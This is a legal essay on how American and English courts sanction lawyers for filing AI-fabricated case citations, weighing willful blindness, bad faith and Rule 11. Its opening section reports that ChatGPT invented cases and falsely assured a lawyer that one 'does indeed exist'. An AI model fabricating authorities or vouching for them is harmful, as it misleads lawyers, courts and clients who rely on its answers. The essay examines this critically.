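The best-known inference of this kind is in Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), from the federal district court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, could not practise in that court, so he kept writing the filings and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed them. Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "like a super search engine".

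He first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit on Mata's claim, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

| Date in 2023 | Steven Schwartz | Peter LoDuca |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Writes the brief from ChatGPT's excerpts, without the full text of any decision it gave him | Reads the brief for flow and grammar, but none of the cases |
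| 1 March | | Signs the brief under penalty of perjury and files it |
| 15 March | Reads Avianca's reply, which lists seven decisions its lawyers cannot find | Forwards the reply to Schwartz unread |
| 11–12 April | Reads orders to produce nine decisions and realises that the court could not find them | Leaves the search to Schwartz, and gets more time by falsely saying that he is on vacation |
| 25 April | Drafts an affidavit attaching excerpts of the cases | Looks the affidavit over and signs it |
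| 25 May | Admits that the cases came from ChatGPT | Files Schwartz's admission with his own affidavit |

Judge Castel considered sanctions under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry. If the other side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and a judge may sanction him for being objectively unreasonable. If the judge raises the matter, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no grace period, and the judge may act as accuser, fact-finder and sentencer. In that situation the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, requires subjective bad faith.

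Castel used the criminal-law test for willful blindness, which he called conscious avoidance, to decide whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He quoted an earlier ruling that evidence sufficient to prove knowledge in a criminal case should also be sufficient for sanctions. The test has an exception for actual belief, so a lawyer who really thought the cases existed could not be in bad faith on this ground.

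Schwartz fits the test well. He looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. ChatGPT had placed *Varghese* in the Federal Reporter, a standard published series of appeals decisions, so a failed search was strong evidence that something was wrong. He testified that he had thought a missing case might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up". Castel did not believe that Schwartz still thought this in May. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's list, understood that the court's own search had failed, and failed to find a second case, *Zicherman*.

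Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". In his first affidavit, he suggested that he had asked before filing and been misled. In his second, he said that he had asked in May, when he already "highly suspected" that the case was fake. Neither version helps him much, because asking the system that produced a citation does not verify it, and changing his story made him less credible about everything else.

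Castel's finding of conscious avoidance concerned the affidavit of 25 April. He could not tell from the testimony whether Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* before the brief of 1 March or only afterwards. Schwartz may therefore have been careless in March and willfully blind in April. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the court's orders.

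### Poor inquiry and no inquiry

LoDuca's case is harder. He had not searched for anything, and he testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel found that LoDuca had consciously avoided the facts by not reading Avianca's reply, either when it arrived or after the court ordered him to produce the cases. The finding is weak for the time when the reply arrived, because a lawyer who forwards a reply unread does not yet know that it accuses him of citing nonexistent cases. Kennedy's child likewise does not know what is in the gift-wrapped package. The court's orders were a much better warning, because judges do not normally ask lawyers for copies of published decisions.

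As another ground, Castel wrote that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing the March brief after making no inquiry was an act of subjective bad faith. This seems wrong as an account of willful blindness, because someone who checks nothing may be completely confident, while someone who checks a little may have done so because he was worried.

The distinction makes more sense as a point about what a person claims by signing. LoDuca may not have known that the cases were fake, but he knew that he had not looked at them, and under Rule 11 his signature counted as a statement that he had made a reasonable inquiry. Castel cited an earlier ruling that a person can act in bad faith by claiming knowledge he knows he does not have. If the engineer signs a sentence saying that she has examined all six records when she has opened none, she knows that the sentence is false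 even if every record is genuine. A prosecutor or judge who relies on that false statement does not need willful blindness. If she signs only to adopt the report's conclusion about the steel, her beliefs about the records matter again.

LoDuca could say he relied on Schwartz's inquiry, as lawyers often rely on colleagues. Castel answered that LoDuca knew Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and the treaty, and that the firm's research tools were limited. Those facts gave LoDuca a reason to check the cases, though they hardly made it probable that the cases were invented. By 25 April he had further evidence in the *Varghese* excerpt attached to his affidavit, which began as a claim over a man's death and then became a claim by a passenger bumped from an overbooked flight. LoDuca had also lied about the vacation, which was dishonest whatever he believed about the cases. The finding of bad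 faith is therefore sound even if the reasoning about his unread mail is not. The two lawyers and their firm, which was jointly responsible under Rule 11, had to pay $5,000.

### A lawyer who trusted the wrong source

Nine months later, another judge of the same court reached the opposite result about a lawyer who had also read none of the cases he cited. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had pleaded guilty to tax evasion and other crimes, asked Judge Furman to end his supervised release early. His lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*), drafted the motion, and Cohen sent him comments from a second lawyer, Danya Perry, who suggested citing some cases. Cohen then emailed Schwartz three nonexistent cases from Google Bard, a chatbot he took to be a "super-charged search engine". Schwartz assumed Perry had found them, and because she had a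 strong reputation, he filed them unread.

Furman called this "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but did not find bad faith. He accepted that Schwartz had never imagined the cases might not exist, and that Schwartz would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen. The cases also supported an uncontroversial point, that judges sometimes end supervised release early, so nothing about them seemed suspicious.

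Furman was surprised that Cohen had misunderstood Bard, given the publicity about chatbots and Google's own warnings, but had no basis to question that Cohen thought the cases were real. He reasoned that it would have been irrational for Cohen to send his lawyer cases he knew were fake, when the lawyer would probably check them. That is a good argument that Cohen did not know they were fake. He may still have suspected it, but a client who sends a doubtful case to a lawyer he expects to check it is hardly avoiding the truth.

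Castel's distinction should have counted against David Schwartz, who also made no inquiry. Furman cited *Mata* but did not discuss the distinction. The two rulings are consistent if making no inquiry is only evidence of bad faith, and its weight depends on what else the lawyer knew. David Schwartz had a good reason to trust his supposed source, had no warning before the judge's order, and did not lie about what had happened. LoDuca had several reasons for doubt and gave a judge a false excuse. This reading also keeps the test subjective. If citing unread cases always meant bad faith, judges would in effect be applying a standard of care.

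### Whether a judge would believe it in 2026

Judges are now less patient with people who say they did not know AI systems could invent sources. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". California's Court of Appeal had already rejected the same excuse from Mostafavi, the lawyer who used ChatGPT to polish his brief and filed it without reading the result, according to a case summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors.

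A court can believe that a lawyer did not know about the errors in her brief and still not excuse her, as in *Fletcher*. Heather Hersh had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The judges found that she had used AI for much or all of it and had verified nothing, and they did not believe her story that the quotations came from public databases. They saw no reason to doubt that she first learned of the errors from their order, but she still had to pay $2,500.

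Other judges have gone further. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (Volokh, 2026) covers *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a ruling by Magistrate Judge Gorenstein from the same district as *Mata* and *Cohen*. In Volokh's excerpt, Gorenstein quotes a statement that courts in the circuit have "repeatedly found" that presenting AI hallucinations as valid case law is subjective bad faith. Taken literally, that would abolish the actual-belief exception, because the filing would establish bad faith whatever the lawyer believed, and it would mean *Cohen* was wrongly decided. Gorenstein did not need so broad a rule, since he also relied on the lawyer's failure to explain fully how she had produced her filings.

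UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the court in *Heimkes* found a lawyer had gone beyond recklessness by filing several pleadings with fabricated citations without first verifying or correcting them. That conclusion is more plausible for repeated filings than it would be for a single brief.

A lawyer who claimed today that she thought chatbots never invent cases would be hard to believe. A claim that she trusted a particular tool because it had been right for months would be easier to believe than in 2023, since the tools are better. David Schwartz instead thought, mistakenly, that a respected colleague had found the cases. Wider knowledge of chatbots does not make that belief implausible, though it is somewhat less reassuring than it was, since the colleague may have used one too. If Furman heard the same evidence in 2026, he could still reasonably believe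 Schwartz, but he might ask why Schwartz had not wondered how Perry found the cases.

### How a warning changes the evidence

A complaint from the other side can turn a remote possibility into a probable one. Suppose that 1% of a tool's citations are fabricated, and that a competent opponent never finds a fabricated case and misses 2% of real ones. Before the complaint, a given citation has a 1% chance of being fake. Once the opponent reports that she cannot find it, the chance is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. If the judge then searches independently and also fails, it rises to about 96%, though that figure is too high if both searchers use the same incomplete database. At a fabrication rate of 17%, the opponent's report alone raises the chance to 91%. Even without these calculations, a lawyer who hears that seven published decisions are missing has reason to worry.

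The warning also changes what counts as avoidance. Not checking may be a lapse of attention before the warning, but afterwards the lawyer has a specific question and an easy way to answer it. Her conduct in this later period matters because Rule 11 covers "later advocating" a filing as well as signing it. Castel treated a failure to correct a pending motion as continued advocacy, so a lawyer who was innocent on the day of filing can be in bad faith a month later even if she writes nothing more.

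In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla considered three faulty filings by Steven Feldman. Two days after the first, a lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of its false citations. Feldman replied that he had been "unable to verify certain citations" because he had given up an expensive database, and asked the other lawyer to check a new draft. The next day he said he had already told the court about the problem, which was untrue. Failla ordered him to explain himself and reminded him of his duty to confirm that the authorities he cited existed, especially when using AI. His response attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from an article about the case. She then told him in writing that he had to know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

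At the hearing, Feldman said he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but he admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered access to the main legal databases, but he "didn't have the time" to go. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited were fake.

Failla found that Feldman "knew, or consciously avoided learning" that his cases did not support a valid legal argument. She also found that he either knew, or was aware of a high probability, that "using AI as he did would generate faulty citations". This second finding is about a method and the batch of citations it produces, like the engineer's belief that 20 unchecked answers contain an error. Such a belief is much easier to prove than a belief about one cited case.

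Failla's finding is very strong for the second and third filings, because by then the other defendant's lawyer had sent Feldman a list of his false citations and she had warned him of the risk. It is less secure for the first. Failla determined that he already knew of the risk, and his email supports her, since he conceded that his tools did not verify some citations. But if he did run three rounds of AI review, that suggests he wanted reassurance and chose a bad way to get it, rather than that he was trying to stay ignorant. Failla doubted much of his account, and the later filings made the point less important. She struck his client's motion and entered judgment against the client, a step she reserved for extreme cases.

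Concealment is weaker evidence of willful blindness than persistence. Mealey's *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (2026) describes a federal judge in Los Angeles who fined a lawyer $2,500 for trying to hide that AI had caused his errors and for not disclosing that it had happened three times. Hiding the cause is dishonest, but it reveals less about what the lawyer believed when he filed, because a merely careless person may also be ashamed and try to cover up the mistake.

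### From inherent risk to knowledge in California

In March 2026, the California Court of Appeal decided *In re Domestic Partnership of Campos and Munoz*, a dispute over a dog named Kyra. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion. Roxanne Bonar, who represented her cousin Munoz for free, relied on two precedents about the parties' emotional well-being. One, *Marriage of Twigg*, did not exist and came from a Reddit article by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale. The other, *Teegarden*, had the name of a real case about spousal support but a false citation.

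When the other side told the appeal court that both authorities were invented, Bonar replied that they were "valid, published precedents" and accused her opponent of failing to do basic research. She added two more citations for *Twigg* and a date of decision, all false and none from the Reddit article. She admitted that the case did not exist only after the court ordered her to produce it. At the hearing she conceded that some of the false information might have come from AI tools. The judges held that her conduct involved an "inherent risk" of citing spurious law and that she had persisted after a warning. They inferred from this that she had "knowingly and unreasonably violated the rules" and fined her $5,000.

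Bonar's persistence supports that inference well. Anyone who looked up the original *Twigg* citation would have found a criminal case called *People v. Mozingo*. Bonar had been told that *Twigg* was invented, yet she confidently defended it without reading it. She either knew that it was fake or took care not to look, unless she was so convinced by what she had in front of her that she had no doubts. She said that she had genuinely believed the article, but her invented details and her failure to explain them make that hard to accept.

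The "inherent risk" half of the reasoning is more doubtful, and it developed over three decisions. In *People v. Alvarez* (2025), in the California Court of Appeal, a defence lawyer, Siddell, had cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented others. He said that he had taken courses on AI and knew it could hallucinate, but felt rushed and verified nothing. Because of this admission, the judges inferred that he had knowingly made a false statement. Two months later, in *Shayan v. Shakib* (2025), the Court of Appeal said that this inference rested on the inherent risk of relying only on AI for citations. It then applied the same reasoning to a lawyer, Farivar, who said that he had used no AI. He had given his staff a draft with placeholders and told them to insert the exact quotations or delete the line.

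Awareness of an inherent risk is the mental state for recklessness. Siddell knew that some AI citations are false, but that doesn't mean he knew, or even thought it likely, that his were. If Farivar gave the instruction to delete anything unverified, that is evidence that he did not want false quotations in the brief. His opposition to sanctions was better evidence against him, because he misdescribed the law again in it after his opponent had complained.

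*Alvarez* can be defended on the same ground that fits LoDuca, because a lawyer who cites a case implies that he has read it, and Siddell knew that he had not. But the judges did not give that reason. In *Shayan* and *Campos*, the court could also impose a fine for any unreasonable violation of its rules, so it did not strictly need to find knowledge. A criminal court that must find knowledge should be cautious about drawing the same inference.

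### People who missed errors they wanted to find

The same court files contain evidence that people also fail to check for reasons other than a wish to stay ignorant. In *Cohen*, government lawyers opposed the motion without noticing that its three cases were fake, though they had every incentive to expose the fakes. In *Campos*, the opposing lawyer drafted the order that cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* against her own client, and a court commissioner signed it. The client's side did not object that the cases were fake until the next year. In *Mata*, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities of their own brief on sanctions. They caught the mistake themselves, and Castel called it innocent.

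None of these people had a motive to stay ignorant. They seem to have assumed that a citation in a legal document refers to a real source. The examples show that missing a fake citation is poor evidence that someone decided not to check. They can't show how common such lapses are, because lawyers who catch a fake citation before filing rarely appear in a judgment.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for a related tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions with less scrutiny than they deserve. Williams describes decades of research on reliance in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, and cites a recent synthesis of more than fifty studies of reliance on generative AI. Researchers usually give people a mixture of right and wrong suggestions and measure how often they accept the right ones and catch the wrong ones. Both rates matter because someone who rejects every suggestion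 catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool.

An experiment of this kind could partly test whether relying on unchecked output is always a choice. Suppose 100 engineers review a report containing a false record and 20 of them miss it, while 45 of another 100 miss it when an AI summary describes the record as accurate. If the engineers were assigned to the two groups at random, the summary caused the extra 25 misses, and differences in honesty do not explain them. But the result would not show what any of the 45 were thinking. Some may have seen the odd reference number and suppressed their doubt, while others never noticed it. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to ask participants whether they were suspicious before revealing the answer, and see who then passed up an easy check.

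Legal work also lacks the more basic measurements that Williams asks for. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge AI-written legal documents, and points out that some errors are invisible in the output. A reader can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but nothing on the page shows that the tool left out a controlling case. The reader can find that omission only by doing the research again. Someone who doesn't check for a fabrication may therefore be avoiding a quick answer, while someone who misses an omission usually has no quick answer available.

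Automation bias matters most when deciding whether someone was reckless. Siddell knew from his courses that AI could hallucinate, but he may not have thought about it while rushing to file. If the risk never entered his mind that day, he did not consciously disregard it. Evidence that fluent answers suppress doubt would make it more plausible that he didn't think of the risk, though a warning the week before would make it less so.

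The same evidence does little to rebut a claim of negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and it may even support the claim. If people predictably miss false citations when they read a polished draft, a reasonable lawyer will look up each citation rather than rely on reading the draft. The example of the government lawyers in *Cohen* reasonably suggests that failing to notice a fake is not always careless, but it does not excuse the lawyer who filed the fake without checking it.

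### Choosing a routine in advance

People cannot decide to notice an error, but they can decide beforehand to open every source, whether or not they have doubts. This routine is not demanding, since Williams describes citation checking as a defined task with adequate tools. Being able to commit to it in advance is a good reply to people who blame automation bias for an error they missed. We can similarly blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though he did not choose to fall asleep.

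An earlier decision not to check can show negligence, recklessness or something close to willful blindness, depending on why the person made it. Suppose that on Monday the engineer decides her office will no longer open the records behind AI-drafted reports, and on Friday she signs the footbridge report without thinking about its records. If she did this to save time, knowing that some false records would get through, she was reckless on Monday. If she never considered that possibility, she was at most negligent. She comes close to willful blindness only if she thought false records were highly probable and dropped the check because finding them would force her to withdraw reports. Even then, a court that requires belief about a particular record may find her belief on Monday too general.

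Failla's ruling moves towards accepting such a belief. One of her reasons for the sanction was Feldman's "knowing decision to use flawed methods" of research and checking, which is a choice about a routine. The same reasoning would be unfair to someone who chose a flawed method in good faith. According to the Daily Journal's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mostafavi ran his brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok after ChatGPT had improved it, and 21 fake quotations still reached the court. His routine was bad because he never compared the quotations with the cases. It is strong evidence that he was negligent, but it is also evidence against a wish not to know.

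A court would have less to infer if lawyers had to state expressly that AI text had been checked. Elrod recounts that the Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court dropped the proposal, concluding that existing rules already required accurate filings. Those rules do require accuracy, but a lawyer can break them without realising it. A lawyer who certified that a human had checked the text, when she knew that nobody had, would be lying even if every citation turned out to be real.

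## Court sanctions that need no proof of bad faith

A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court vouches for its contents, even if no rule requires her to include a statement about AI. Judges can therefore punish a false citation without determining what she believed about it. They ask whether the case exists, whether it supports the argument and whether she read it before signing. A sincere belief that the case was real would defeat an accusation of willful blindness, but it does not settle any of these questions.

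### Which powers depend on the lawyer's state of mind

Judges have several powers to punish lawyers, and only some of them work this way.

| Power | State of mind required | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, when the other side asks | None, if the lawyer's inquiry was unreasonable | Fines, training, the other side's legal fees |
| Rule 11, when the judge raises it | Bad faith in the Second Circuit, but not in most others | Fines and training, but not legal fees |
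| Appellate Rule 38, on frivolous appeals | None | The other side's costs and legal fees |
| Appellate Rule 46, on lawyers' conduct | None in general | Fines, suspension, disbarment |
| Professional conduct rules | None for competence and diligence; knowledge for false statements | Reprimand, suspension, disbarment |
| Inherent power, which courts have without any statute or rule | Bad faith or its equivalent | Fines, legal fees, dismissal of the case |

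Rodriguez recounts that from 1938 judges applied a subjective bad-faith test under Rule 11 and rarely sanctioned anyone. In 1983, the Supreme Court replaced that test with a duty of reasonable inquiry and made sanctions compulsory, which critics said would discourage novel arguments. In 1993, it made sanctions optional and added a 21-day grace period for lawyers accused by an opponent. The committee behind the 1993 changes remarked that judges would ordinarily raise the matter themselves only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Appeals courts have disagreed about that remark ever since. The First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits still ask only whether the lawyer was reasonable. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh look for conduct akin to contempt, and the Second requires bad faith.

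It isn't clear how much "akin to contempt" adds. In *Flowz Digital*, Judge Blumenfeld, who sits within the Ninth Circuit, raised the matter himself and fined the lawyer for relying on Lexis+ AI, despite the lawyer's claim of good faith. In that court, at least, the phrase seems to concern how serious the conduct was more than what the lawyer believed.

The disagreement matters because judges raised the problem themselves in most of the 50 Rule 11 cases on false citations that Rodriguez lists. An opponent has little reason to ask for sanctions, because a lawyer who withdraws the false citations in time doesn't have to pay for the hours the opponent spent looking for them.

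A court may want to find bad faith even when it can impose sanctions without it, as Judge Bush (2026) explained for the Sixth Circuit in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Van Irion and Russ Egli represented a man who had sued a Tennessee city over events at its 2022 fireworks show. Their appeal briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered them to supply copies of the cases they cited and say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it.

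Bush first applied Rule 38. He held that the way a lawyer argues an appeal can make it frivolous, even if a better lawyer could have found something to say and nobody intended it to be frivolous. But Rule 38 only lets a court make the lawyer compensate the other side. Bush also wanted to fine Irion and Egli, so he used the court's inherent power, which required him to find bad faith. Under the Sixth Circuit's test, bad faith requires that the case lacked merit, that the lawyers knew or should have known this, and that they had an improper motive.

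"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the finding against Irion and Egli rests mostly on their motive. Bush found an improper motive in their attempt to force a result that the law did not allow, and in their refusal to explain the citations. The refusal is much stronger evidence, because a lawyer who wrongly thinks his cases are real also thinks the law allows the result he wants. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations, though it did not need to, since the lawyers were responsible for them either way.

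### *LNU v. Blanche*

*LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a Ninth Circuit order disciplining two immigration lawyers from Orange, California, gives the fullest account of the duty a lawyer takes on by signing a filing. One of them, Mike Sethi, had signed an opening brief for three people seeking asylum. The brief cited two cases that do not exist, *Eduardo v. Garland* and *Lay v. Holder*, and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out any of these errors.

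Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two fake cases while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then filed a motion to replace them with the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, calling the mistakes "typographical errors". At the argument, Rounds said it looked like "a copy and paste error or something like that". He told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded under further questioning that somebody might have. He also said that a writer who was not yet licensed to practise had drafted the briefs and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The two lawyers later accepted that one of their writers had probably used AI against the firm's policy.

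The judges treated the filing and the explanations as separate breaches. For the filing, they held that it was "ultimately irrelevant" whether anyone at the firm had used AI or known that it makes mistakes, because the breach occurs when a lawyer signs and files a brief, not during research and drafting. Only Sethi had signed, so only he was at fault for the briefs. The judges did not excuse him for leaving the checking to subordinates or for not knowing about the AI. He and Rounds had told the court that they did not normally vet the writers' citations, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

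Sethi had broken two kinds of rule. California's rules on competence and diligence require reasonable care, like the law of negligence. Federal appellate Rule 28 requires lawyers to support their contentions with authorities, and a nonexistent case is not an authority, however careful the lawyer was. If a lawyer cites a case she read in a reputable database, and it turns out that a hacker planted it there, she has been careful but her brief still lacks an authority. A sensible court would not punish her, and the Ninth Circuit said that not every minor typing error in a citation is a violation. Sethi had not read the cases, so the difference between the two kinds of rule did not matter there.

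For the explanations, however, the judges had to consider what the two men thought, because California's rule on candor forbids only knowingly false statements and defines knowledge as actual knowledge. They inferred that both men had known the errors were not innocent slips. The citations are good evidence for this. The fake *Eduardo* was supposedly on page 742 of volume 28 of the law reports, while *Udo* is on page 1198 of volume 32, and a typing slip does not change a name, a volume and a page at once. Sethi had also asked to change the brief's description of what *Lay* decided, replacing "affidavits" with "corroboration", and *Lai* does not mention affidavits. *Eduardo* also appeared in another of Sethi's briefs, with the same volume and page. Copying and pasting could explain why it appeared in both briefs, but not where it came from.

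Other parts of the inference are weaker. The judges cited the "inherent risk" of filing briefs without reading the cases. That reasoning comes from *Campos*, and it is no better evidence of knowledge here than it was there. The judges also reasoned that Rounds must have known his denials were false because he admitted minutes later that AI use was possible, but he may only then have started to think about it. Their fallback argument is much stronger. Even if Rounds did not know that someone had used AI, he could not have known that nobody had. A lawyer who says "no" when the honest answer is "I don't know" misstates his own knowledge. The judges described the two lawyers' false statements collectively as made "knowingly or recklessly", and recklessness is the safer description of Rounds's denials.

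The asylum seekers had won their petition, but the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI and that the signer has checked the citations. The judges said that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

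### Similar errors, very different penalties

Four other federal appeals courts sanctioned or admonished lawyers over false citations in February and March 2026. In the Tenth Circuit's *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026), Maryland lawyer Kusmin Amarsingh represented herself against the airline, which had left her off an overbooked flight. She admitted that ChatGPT had supplied seven nonexistent cases and that she had not checked them. She also suggested that an algorithm makes such tools "grab" the wrong cases intentionally. The judges appreciated her candor but not her attempt to blame Frontier and the court's clerks for other problems with her case. According to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations*, they held that the fake cases broke the ban on frivolous arguments and ordered her to pay the other side. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals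 Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reported that they also sent the ruling to Maryland's disciplinary authorities.

The Seventh Circuit was more lenient in *Dec v. Mullin*. The lawyer, a former chief immigration judge, had cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in a passage on the standard of review. At oral argument, she denied using AI. She later wrote to the court that she had copied the cases from another brief, which could not be located, and apologised for not checking them (National Law Review, *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear*, 2026). The judges called her denial "plausible" (Bott, *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*, 2026) and issued only an admonition. The law firm Kegler Brown notes that they did not require a finding of bad faith.

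In *Fletcher*, Chief Judge Elrod relied on both Rule 46 and the Fifth Circuit's inherent power to fine Heather Hersh. Elrod made no express finding of bad faith, although a month later Bush treated such a finding as essential to using the inherent power. Hersh's evasive answers might well have supported one. She had also been warned in June 2025, when a magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case but chose not to fine her because he trusted that she had learned to be careful and candid.

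| Case | Basis and state of mind | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amarsingh*, Tenth Circuit | Ban on frivolous arguments | Cited seven fake cases; admitted using ChatGPT when ordered to explain | $1,000 to the other side; disciplinary referral |
| *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit | Rule 46 and inherent power; no express finding of bad faith | Included 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements; gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
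| *Whiting*, Sixth Circuit | Rule 38, no intent needed; inherent power, bad faith found | Made over two dozen fake citations and misstatements; refused to answer the court | $15,000 each; the other side's legal fees and double costs |
| *Dec*, Seventh Circuit | No finding of bad faith required | Cited two fake cases and a false quotation; denied using AI, then explained and apologised | Admonition |
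| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit | None for signing; knowledge for the false explanations | Cited two fake cases and several false quotations; blamed typing errors and denied using AI | $2,500 each; six-month suspension |

The main difference between Sethi's case and *Dec* is that one court believed the lawyer's explanation and the other did not. The number of false citations explains little, because Sethi's opening brief contained about as many as the brief in *Dec*, though Sethi also had fake cases in other pending briefs. In both cases, a lawyer appeared before the judges and denied that AI was involved.

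A lawyer's state of mind therefore matters again when the judge chooses a penalty. Elrod and the Ninth Circuit both suggested that the lawyers would have received lighter penalties if they had been more candid. This is reasonable, since a careless lawyer who admits the mistake is less dangerous than one who lies. But considering state of mind at this stage protects the lawyer less than a formal bad-faith test would, because a judge who doubts the lawyer's honesty can increase the penalty without finding dishonesty to any set standard.

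A duty that depends on signing also doesn't cover lawyers who fail to catch errors in an opponent's brief. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) quotes the judges in *Dec* as troubled, "albeit to a lesser degree", that the opposing lawyers had not caught the errors. The judges did not sanction those lawyers, who had not signed the brief.

The Seventh Circuit has still imposed sanctions since *Dec*. Two months later, it fined an immigration lawyer $5,000 over two briefs full of material invented by ChatGPT, according to Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*. The court's recent guidance has helped at least one lawyer, however. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reported that an Indiana judge cited it when he imposed a $2,000 sanction instead of the $7,500 that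 a magistrate judge had recommended.

### The English threshold for contempt

English judges can also make a lawyer pay costs that she wasted through negligence, and can refer her to her professional regulator. Contempt of court, which a judge can punish with prison, requires much more than carelessness.

The High Court applied these distinctions in *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with a claim against Qatar National Bank. Sarah Forey, a junior barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the judges did not accept her account of where the cases came from. They concluded that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied about it in a signed witness statement. Both would be contempt, so her conduct met the threshold for starting contempt proceedings.

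This deals neatly with uncertainty about someone's state of mind, since the judges did not have to decide which kind of dishonesty had occurred. But it works only if the two possibilities are the only ones. A muddled barrister who had copied the cases from somebody else's notes would fit neither. The judges decided not to start proceedings, partly because Forey was so junior, and referred her to her regulator instead. They warned that their decision was not a precedent.

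In the bank case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, using AI among other tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The judges harshly criticised the solicitor for relying on his client for legal research, but held that his conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt because he had not realised that the cases were fake. He too was referred to his regulator. An English lawyer in David Schwartz's position in *Cohen* would probably escape contempt but still have to answer for his carelessness.

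### Whether Rule 11 should drop bad faith

American law professors have disagreed about whether Rule 11 is adequate for these cases. According to Rodriguez, Jessica Gunder objected in 2024 that the rule does not cover discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and that its 21-day grace period lets lawyers avoid sanctions easily. Gunder also expected judges to punish only lawyers who had lied or been deliberately indifferent to obvious facts, but judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in most of the cases Rodriguez lists, including for unintentional errors. Her procedural doubts have proved more accurate. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge had to use other powers because the false citations were in discovery motions.

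Rodriguez wants three main changes to the rule. Judges would apply the same objective standard whether or not they had raised the matter themselves, lawyers who cite nonexistent authorities could no longer avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting the filing within 21 days, and judges could award legal fees without waiting for a motion. The first change is aimed mainly at the Second Circuit, because Rodriguez fears that the decision in *Cohen* gives lawyers there a defence of honest ignorance. At least two judges have followed *Cohen*. One in New York declined to fine a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases, and one in Virginia declined to sanction a lawyer who had cited two.

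The Second Circuit adopted its bad-faith requirement in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), a dispute over pasta sauce labels in which lawyers had let a client submit a false statement. Two of the three judges thought that lawyers would hold back submissions they ought to make if they feared a judge's hindsight and had no chance to withdraw a filing. Judge Underhill dissented, arguing that the committee's phrase "akin to a contempt of court" had predicted when judges would act and was not meant to restrict them. He also pointed out that the drafters had abandoned the bad-faith test in 1983 and had not restored it.

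Underhill has the better reading of the history, but the majority's worry about vigorous advocacy deserves an answer. Protecting such advocacy is a poor reason to tolerate citations to nonexistent cases, which no client needs, but a much better reason to tolerate bold readings of real ones. The Ninth Circuit conceded in *LNU* that some AI inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, and a judge who has already accused a lawyer of misreading a precedent is badly placed to decide whether the reading was reasonable.

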